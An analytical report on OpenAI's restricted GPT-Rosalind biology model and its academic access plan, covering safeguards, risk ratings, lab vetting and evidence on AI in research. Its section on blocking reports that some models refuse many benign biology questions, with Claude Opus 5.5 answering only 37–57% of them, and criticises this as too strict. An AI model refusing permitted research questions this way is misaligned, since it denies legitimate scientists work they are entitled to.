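The third safeguard is monitoring. OpenAI uses automated classifiers to detect signs of misuse and combines their results with information about the account and the organisation. Where specialists are available, they review some of the riskier activity. They consider whether the work fits the lab's approved purpose, so the same question about a dangerous virus could be routine from one lab and alarming from another. OpenAI can then ask for an explanation, add monitoring, require the lab to fix a security problem, or narrow or revoke its access.

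An honest lab could also lose access this way. OpenAI's system card gives no deadline for a review and no route of appeal, so a lab that studies pathogens should have a fallback before building a project around GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also looks for material changes in how a customer uses the model or who uses it. A lab that starts work on a new pathogen should tell OpenAI before its members begin asking the model about it.

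The fourth safeguard is a set of security duties in the customer's contract, which include training users and guarding against misuse by insiders.

OpenAI runs its widely available flagship models with automated monitors that can block an unsafe answer in real time. The June release of GPT-Rosalind had no such monitors, so only the model's own refusal could stop a dangerous answer from reaching an approved user. A reviewer might find the conversation only after the user had read the answer. Revoking access at that point would still be valuable, because an attacker would probably need help for weeks or months. Some people will also behave better when their name is on the account.

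### What changed with Discovery and GPT-Rosalind-6

Sponsored labs may get different safeguards from the June ones. The Discovery tier adds safeguards and stricter monitoring, but OpenAI does not say on its help page whether these include real-time blocking. The additions let OpenAI rely less on vetting Discovery users, which seems sensible for small labs with no compliance staff.

Some labs will get more refusals because of these safeguards. A PI can find out how many by listing the legitimate questions that general models refused last term and asking the sponsored model the same questions in the first week. If Discovery refuses most of them too, the lab loses its best reason to want GPT-Rosalind.

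In its October 30 addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI covers "system safeguards" as well as the model's behaviour. The June card had a section only on boundaries within the model, so OpenAI has probably added some protection outside it. OpenAI also kept four risk tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting but replaced two on protein and DNA design with four new ones. These cover the viral shells used in gene therapy, a human signalling protein, how coronaviruses enter cells, and the joint evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria carry). The new tests appear to measure more directly whether a model can predict what a biological change will do.

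### Why OpenAI rates the model High but not Critical

OpenAI rates dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which matches safeguards to risks. In biology, a High rating means roughly that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known threat. A Critical rating means that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people.

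According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), all three general models in that family are rated High in biology, and OpenAI released them widely with blocking in place. A High rating alone therefore does not lead OpenAI to restrict a model. GPT-Rosalind needs a restricted release mainly because it refuses fewer requests than they do.

The table shows the six tests behind the June rating, with scores from OpenAI. GPT-5.5 Pro is the general model run with about ten times the computing budget.

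| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% | None given |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% | None given |
| Specialist knowledge relevant to biological threats | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% | None given |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% | None given |
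| Recognising which designed protein binds its target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Designing DNA that binds a given protein | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |

OpenAI states that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matches or beats GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. It also scores less than a point lower on published protocols and DNA design, but differences that small could easily be chance.

The most important result for safety is GPT-Rosalind's 9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on unpublished protocols, which amounts to about 14 more correct answers on a 156-question test. The questions depend on practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and lacking it is one of the main obstacles for an untrained attacker. New graduate students lack it too, and OpenAI cannot offer them this improvement without offering it to anyone else who gets a seat.

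Both design scores are far below their thresholds, which supports the decision not to rate the model Critical. For the other four tests, an outsider cannot tell what score would have changed the rating. OpenAI built the model, ran most of the tests itself and had its own Safety Advisory Group approve the safeguards, so readers have to trust the company for much of the assessment.

The protein-binding score is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model gets four attempts to find the one binder among five candidates. If a correct answer means naming only that protein, picking one candidate at random each time would succeed at least once 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), which is above the threshold. But OpenAI did not tell the model how many proteins bind. GPT-Rosalind may have scored 3.1% largely because it named too many, and its ability to rank the candidates could be better than the score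 suggests.

Protein design has also advanced since June. OpenAI reported in November that proteins designed by its general GPT-6 models had bound to targets in laboratory tests, which are much stronger evidence of ability than a multiple-choice problem. Designing such a protein is far short of making a weapon, but the June scores are no longer a good guide to what OpenAI's models can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests for High from those for Critical, which makes the reasoning easier to follow. Turner quotes an exercise from it in which two experts in pandemic science used GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual restrictions and concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is reassuring, but the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge. A trained scientist could steer the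 model much more closely.

The same card includes a test of how much of a laboratory project the model can run by itself in simulation. The test bears directly on the second part of the Critical definition, but OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for it.

### What blocking costs

The best public measure of how models handle these questions is a benchmark from SecureBio, a US biosecurity organisation. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them by risk:

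- 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Models should refuse these for general users.
- 149 concern dual-use research with notable potential for misuse. Models should refuse these for general users but can answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 concern benign biology, including harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Models should always answer these.

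The middle group is the best argument for trusted access, because the right response to these questions depends on who is asking, and no filter can determine that from the question alone. A better filter could still learn to separate the first group from the third.

Marshall and colleagues gave each prompt ten times to each of 52 models. Models that refused more of the hazardous prompts also tended to refuse more of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the first two groups, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the benign prompts, the lowest share. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts.

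Anthropic's later Claude Opus 5.5 blocked far more. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that it answered 37.3% of the 144 benign prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5. It still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio traced the change to Anthropic's system-level blocks, and Anthropic has confirmed it has been reducing false positives.

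Within a week, Anthropic unblocked nearly 30 harmless questions with almost no measured loss of safety. The October setting was clearly too strict. The November setting still blocks more than 40% of benign prompts, which would infuriate a virologist. A plant biologist would probably notice much less, since 10 of the 24 benign themes were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary.

OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5, by contrast, answered about 98% or more of the benign prompts, so a lab using it would rarely have had trouble with harmless questions. It was also fairly permissive with the hazardous prompts, refusing 67.2% in May and only 52.3% in July. A lab used to GPT-5.5 would therefore benefit from GPT-Rosalind's permissiveness mostly in dual-use work, and would benefit less than OpenAI's description might suggest. Newer general models may block more, since OpenAI described the safeguards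 on GPT-5.6 as its "most robust yet". A PI should count refusals with a current model before deciding that the lab has a problem.

BioTIER measures whether an answer contains the information the user wanted, but not whether that information is correct or would help anyone carry out the task, so a confident mistake counts as a dangerous answer. Marshall and colleagues report no results for GPT-Rosalind, and nobody outside OpenAI has published how the model handles the 249 prompts it should not answer even for verified researchers. OpenAI could settle this by letting SecureBio test both tiers.

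### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic also gives approved users a less restricted model. Biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged its earlier Claude Opus 4.8 plausibly able to help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but not to help experts create new ones. This distinction is close to the one OpenAI draws between High and Critical. The companies differ more in what they let unvetted users do. Anthropic's general models block many more biology questions than OpenAI's, so a scientist gains more from Anthropic's approval than from OpenAI's.

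Anthropic's approved organisations also get its most capable model, Mythos. A lab on the Academic Plan will more likely get a version of OpenAI's June model, which newer general models outperform in chemistry and probably genomics. Mythos is the better choice for a lab that needs both a strong model and fewer refusals, but an organisation has to apply for it, and a PI may find it hard to persuade a university to apply for one group. OpenAI's plan is easier for a small lab to join, and for the same reason it places more of the responsibility for safety on the PI.

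### Whether vetting suits a university lab

OpenAI wrote its June requirements for organisations with "a strong security and governance posture". A drug company usually has security staff, a formal process for departing employees and managers who can investigate a complaint. A university lab may instead rely on its principal investigator and a graduate student who knows about computers, with records kept in a shared spreadsheet.

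| What OpenAI asked of customers in June | Difficulty in a university lab | What the PI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access: each person gets only the access their work requires | Labs tend to give everyone the same tools | Give GPT-Rosalind only to members who need it; the others can use general models |
| Strong control over identities | Members share a login on the computer at the bench | Use individual accounts with two-factor sign-in |
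| Removal of people who no longer need the model | Students and visitors come and go all year | Remove access on the person's last day |
| Controls on insider risk | Members depend on the PI for references and pay | Name someone outside the lab who can receive concerns |
| Role-based access controls | The plan's workspace lacks the custom roles of Enterprise and Edu accounts | Keep a dated list of who has access and why |

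Turnover is easy to underestimate. In a lab of eight, five people might leave and be replaced during a year, so 13 people would have used the model. If the PI reviews the member list only once a term, a student who leaves just after a review could keep access for about four months. Most labs already collect keys when people leave, and the PI can remove their accounts at the same time.

Shared logins undermine monitoring as well as security. If five people use one account and OpenAI flags a conversation, neither OpenAI nor the PI can easily tell who wrote it. OpenAI might then restrict the whole lab. OpenAI bans shared credentials, but the ban will be inconvenient at the bench, so the PI has to enforce it.

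The harder problem is that the PI decides who needs the model, watches for misuse and reports it, but also depends on the same people to finish the work on a grant. A student who suspects a colleague may not want to cause trouble for the PI, who writes the student's references. If the PI misuses the model, nobody else in the workspace has the authority to intervene.

Universities that receive federal money for genetic engineering research generally have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments and knows which labs handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI could require a biosafety officer's signature for labs that work with human pathogens. A PI can ask for that oversight without waiting for OpenAI to require it, and doing so might make the application more convincing.

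US law is stricter about access to pathogens. The federal government must check each person's background before they can handle the most dangerous ones. OpenAI's public guidance doesn't describe a comparable check on every member of an academic lab. A lighter check is reasonable for a model, since advice is less dangerous than a virus, but approving a PI reveals very little about a visiting student who joins six months later.

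I would not expect any of this to matter much for a group that analyses crop genomes. Its members have little reason to ask sensitive questions, and any that did not fit their work would be easy to spot through monitoring.

 

Members of a lab that studies human pathogens would benefit most from a model that refuses less, but their normal work would also make misuse easiest to hide. Vetting only the principal investigator is therefore not enough for such a lab.

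### What the trial with novices can show

The most direct evidence on whether AI helps people do laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. The AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the set.

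This is a useful check on the benchmark scores. By mid-2025, models already did well on written questions about laboratory work, but novices with access to them did not do much better in the lab, evidently because they still had trouble turning good advice into a working experiment.

But the trial does not show that AI gave no help. Marshall and colleagues point out that so few people in either group finished that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. If, hypothetically, 4 of 76 novices had finished without AI and 8 of 76 had finished with it, AI would have doubled the success rate, yet a difference that size could easily be chance. Some results on individual tasks and intermediate steps did suggest a benefit.

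The result is also weak evidence about GPT-Rosalind in a university lab. The models in the trial date from mid-2025, about a year before GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Later models may give better advice, notice more of a user's mistakes or handle more of the planning. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with them to find out.

Trained scientists might gain less from the models than novices because they already know the basics, or more because they can judge the advice and carry it out. A trial of novices cannot show which is true. Everyone in a sponsored lab has some training or works with people who have it, so this gap in the evidence matters more for the Academic Plan than the age of the models.

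### The case for wider access and the case for caution

OpenAI bases its case for wider access on defence, and argued when it launched its biodefence programme that institutions working against biological threats "need equally powerful tools" as AI advances. Many university labs do this kind of work without calling it biodefence. A group that studies how immune cells respond to a virus may produce the knowledge behind a later vaccine, and it loses a little time whenever a model refuses a legitimate question.

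This argument does not justify giving a permissive model to everyone in a lab that mostly needs help with code.

Supporters of access can also point out that attackers have other options. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and anyone can download that model. Withholding GPT-Rosalind from a university would deny honest scientists a good tool without keeping that information from an attacker.

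The reply is that an answer is only dangerous if it works. Marshall and colleagues did not score answers for accuracy, and they note that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are still less capable than the best restricted ones. In OpenAI's risk tests, GPT-Rosalind's clearest advantage was in fixing failed experiments, which a permissive but weaker model may do badly. This reply will become less convincing as open models improve, so OpenAI should review its restrictions against the models people can download at the time.

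One reason for caution is the number of people who could get access. If OpenAI approved 1,000 labs with eight members each, 8,000 people could use the model, and OpenAI might have looked closely at only the 1,000 principal investigators. Almost all the others would be harmless, but biological misuse takes only one capable person, and insiders have been a danger before. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

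Defenders of the plan can answer that such a person already has the training, materials and colleagues to do harm, so GPT-Rosalind would add little. That is plausible for the June model, given its low design scores. It is less safe to assume for later models, because the Critical threshold is meant for models that could help an expert do something new.

Discovery looks like a reasonable compromise for most university labs. Its stricter monitoring covers some of what a PI cannot supervise, and routine work with sequencing data and papers should rarely trigger its safeguards. The Research tier needs more than a lab head's approval. For labs that work with dangerous pathogens, OpenAI should verify each named user and involve the university's biosafety office before it removes the extra safeguards. It should also publish how many academic accounts it has reviewed, restricted and restored, so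 that universities can judge whether the monitoring catches misuse or mostly interrupts legitimate work.

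## Judging what sponsored access does for academic research

OpenAI also argues for sponsored access on grounds of fairness. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), its July announcement of a programme of free general-model accounts, says the benefits of the most advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The Academic Plan applies much the same idea to GPT-Rosalind.

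To support this claim, OpenAI would have to show that labs with little money get access, that they use it for research, and that their research goes better as a result. Evidence for the first two is much easier to collect. OpenAI's *Speeding Up Science* proposes tracking how many institutions have working access to large-scale computing and how many federal grants include AI modelling. Both numbers could rise without any additional discoveries, so the measures of output that OpenAI also calls for matter more.

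OpenAI does not appear to have published how many labs have applied to the Academic Plan or what they have done with it. The closest evidence comes from the July programme, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers.

### Demand for free accounts

By August 10, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and planned a lottery for the first 10,000. The 65,000 figure assumes that every applicant would bring the maximum of four collaborators.

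Scientists clearly wanted the accounts, but that is weak evidence of how much they needed them. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) compared the offer to a $200-a-month subscription, and many people who would never pay $20 will fill in a form to get that for free. OpenAI limited the first round to universities with high research activity. A new PI at one of these universities may have almost no money, but a biologist at a small teaching college probably has less and could not apply.

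On November 16, OpenAI published what it had learned from the pilot and changed the terms.

| | July pilot | November round |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | ChatGPT Pro | ChatGPT Plus |
| List price per seat | About $200 a month | $20 a month |
| Collaborators per researcher | Up to four | Up to two |
| Selection | Lottery | First come, first served |
| Size | 10,000 seats at first | 50,000 grants, up to 150,000 seats |
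| Target for the whole programme | 100,000 researchers | 200,000 researchers |

By then, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers and moved new grants to Plus because most participants' usage would have fit within the Plus limits.

The programme doubled its target but offers much less per person. At list prices, a year of Pro for 100,000 people would cost $240 million, and a year of Plus for 150,000 would cost $36 million. The trade is still sensible if most scientists never reach the Plus limits, though the few who run long analyses lose out.

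Dropping the lottery also makes it harder to tell whether free access works. A lottery among eligible applicants creates two similar groups, one with accounts and one without, so a researcher could compare their later preprints, grants and citations. Some losers will have bought their own subscriptions or joined in a later round, which would make the comparison less clear, but it would still be far better evidence than a survey. First-come, first-served allocation mostly separates people who heard early from people who heard late. OpenAI should publish a comparison of the lottery's winners and losers, which it does not appear to have done.

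### What scientists did with the accounts

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) covers 1,819 scientists in the pilot and more than half a million of their messages. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Software sorted the messages by research activity, and the team saw only the categories. This protected the scientists' privacy, but it meant the team could not check the sorting by hand.

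On average, 28% of a scientist's research messages were for reading and learning and 27% were for writing and communication, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the study. About 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, which the study defined as sending at least three such messages. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in 23% of the messages about ideas. More often, they supplied a question or an idea and asked for help with it.

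The scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. Of the 251 who answered a survey, 45.4% listed the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, making it the most common problem named.

More than a quarter of the scientists used AI to assess manuscripts, according to a Nature report relayed in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). Many journals restrict or ban this in peer review. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen, told Nature that few authors declare their use of AI in writing, although most journals require them to.

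Even light editing may be worth declaring. Torres describes work by researchers at Princeton and the University of California, San Diego, in which edits limited to grammar produced nearly 70% more essays that took a neutral position. An edit that turns "did not reduce" into "may not have reduced" changes the finding, even if a cautious author might welcome the blander wording.

### Time saved and research results

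The surveyed scientists estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. Their estimate was highest for writing research software, at 2.83 times, and lowest for research administration, at 1.35 times. The survey had no comparison group, and its respondents had signed up for free AI and then chosen to take part. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubts the estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly.

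Even if the estimate is right, a biology lab should expect a smaller gain overall. Suppose a mouse study takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent breeding animals and running experiments and 40 spent reading, coding and writing. If AI makes the desk work 1.9 times as fast, it takes 21 weeks instead of 40, and the whole study takes 81 weeks, a saving of 19%.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and academic partners, found signs of this limit. It combined data from about 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent verifying output, and a shift towards safer questions. These are also self-reports, and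 Google sells AI, but people who want to praise a tool have little reason to report a backlog that doesn't exist.

The backlog complicates OpenAI's argument about fairness, because giving rich and poor labs the same model could widen the gap between them. A lab that can test only ten ideas a year gains little from having 40 instead of 15, unless the model is good at picking the best ten. A rich lab can hire two more technicians and test the rest.

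Studies of published papers avoid the problem of self-reporting. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined 2.1 million preprints and used a text detector to estimate when each author began writing with AI. After they began, authors posted about a third more papers on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. Researchers at Asian institutions gained the most, by up to 89%, probably because writing in English had taken them more time. This is good evidence that AI can help scientists who start at a disadvantage, although the Academic Plan's US-only rule excludes those scientists.

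More papers need not mean better science. In the same study, polished and complex prose was associated with a higher chance of journal publication among papers the detector did not flag, but a lower chance among those it did. Detectors also make mistakes, and some researchers may have adopted AI just when they had more results to write up.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower. The threefold difference is not an estimate of how many more papers scientists would publish if given a free account, because much of this work used older machine-learning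 methods rather than chatbots, and ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI.

The narrowing is consistent with the tilt towards safer questions in Google's survey. It also matches a concern about OpenAI's pilot from Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant, that scientists who ask AI for ideas may crowd into the same popular topics. Chris Liao, the pilot study's first author, told Nature that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas reach final papers. A PI can at least have lab members write down their own ideas before asking the model for any.

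### Labs outside the United States

The Academic Plan is hard to reconcile with a promise to spread the benefits of AI, because it sponsors US universities, which already include many of the world's best-funded labs. OpenAI can reply that eligible organisations elsewhere have been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind since September, and that its general programme reaches many countries. Checking labs is also easier within one country, which matters for a model that refuses fewer requests.

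Although this is a fair reason to start the plan in the United States, it is a poor one for keeping it there. The institutional route costs money, so it is least useful to the labs OpenAI says it wants to help. The plan does benefit struggling labs at US state universities, and OpenAI could show how often by publishing approvals by type of university and size of research budget.

### Dependence on a free model

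A lab that builds its methods around GPT-Rosalind may find it hard to stop using it when the sponsorship ends. The offer can also change quickly. In the pilot, new grants in November were for a cheaper subscription and smaller teams than those in July.

The lab can protect itself by keeping its scripts and procedures outside ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google also compete for the same scientists. Dependence is therefore a bigger danger to people's skills than to the lab's files. A student who has always cleaned datasets with the model can't easily work without it, so each student should do at least one full analysis by hand.

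The other difficulty is paying for the model after a free year, because an application to the National Institutes of Health often takes nine or ten months to turn into funding. A PI who wants a grant in place by then would have to include the cost in an application during the first two or three months, before knowing whether the model is worth it.

### Reproducing results from a closed model

GPT-Rosalind runs only on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI released a newer version about two weeks after announcing the plan. A scientist who wants to repeat a result in 2029 may find that the version used is no longer available. OpenAI lets Research customers keep selecting the 5.5 model for existing workflows, but its help page lists no end date for that access.

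Saving the code resolves much of this objection, but not when the result is the model's own judgement. If a lab uses GPT-Rosalind to classify 2,000 abstracts by whether they support a drug target, nobody can repeat that step exactly without the same model. Restricted access makes this worse than with an ordinary commercial model, because a journal reviewer in Germany can't buy a subscription to check the result. For these steps, a lab should have two people independently label a random sample of perhaps 100 items and publish how often the model's labels matched theirs.

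### What OpenAI gains

Outlook Business describes the July programme as part of a strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in scientific research. Students who learn on one company's tools may ask for them in their next job. OpenAI also gets feedback, usage data for studies such as the pilot report, and well-known scientists to feature in its announcements.

None of this makes the offer bad for science. Instrument makers have long given universities discounts for the same reasons, and labs have gotten useful microscopes that way. But because OpenAI gains from the offer, readers should give less weight to praise from sponsored labs, and those labs should declare free access in their papers as they would any other donation.

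OpenAI counts the July programme towards a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say in the announcement whether it values free seats at list price or at what they cost to run, which could be much less.

### Public computing and open-weight models

Public funding could provide access with fewer conditions. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot launched by the US National Science Foundation in January 2024, lets researchers apply for computing time and other AI resources. Public funders can choose projects by scientific merit and publish the results of each round, but applications take time, and a small lab may lack the staff to use a supercomputer.

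Public programmes can still depend on a company. Under the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, OpenAI is providing $4 million of Codex access to about 2,000 researchers, or about $2,000 each. The programme decides who takes part, but the model stays closed.

Open-weight models address the reproducibility problem because a lab can download one, keep the exact version for ten years and give it to anyone who wants to check a result. The lab can also run the model on a university's secure cluster, so controlled-access genomes need not go to an outside company. Torres points to freephdlabor, a free framework that coordinates several AI agents through a research project, as an open counterpart to the companies' products. But freephdlabor still needs a model, and the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

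They are not necessarily cheap either. Suppose a server that can run a large open model rents for $20 an hour, and each of the 960 yearly analyses in the earlier example takes half an hour. The server would cost $9,600 a year, not including staff to maintain the system, compared with $3,840 for GPT-Rosalind at list price. A university that shared the server among 30 labs could pay much less per lab.

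For a single lab this year, the Academic Plan is the easier choice, and accepting it does not prevent the lab from switching later. The decision is different for a funder, because shared servers and staff to run open models would help labs that OpenAI does not select and would remain available if a company changed its offer.

### Independent reaction to the plan

Very little independent comment on the Academic Plan has appeared. Sina Finance reported the basic terms the day after the launch, without assessing them. Torres criticised the Workbench as a closed system more than a month before the plan launched, and the scientists quoted in Nature were discussing the general programme's pilot.

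The plan was seven weeks old in early December, and a lab that joined in November may not have finished its first serious analysis. The most useful reaction would come from a lab that OpenAI did not choose to feature, and would describe failed analyses as well as successful ones.
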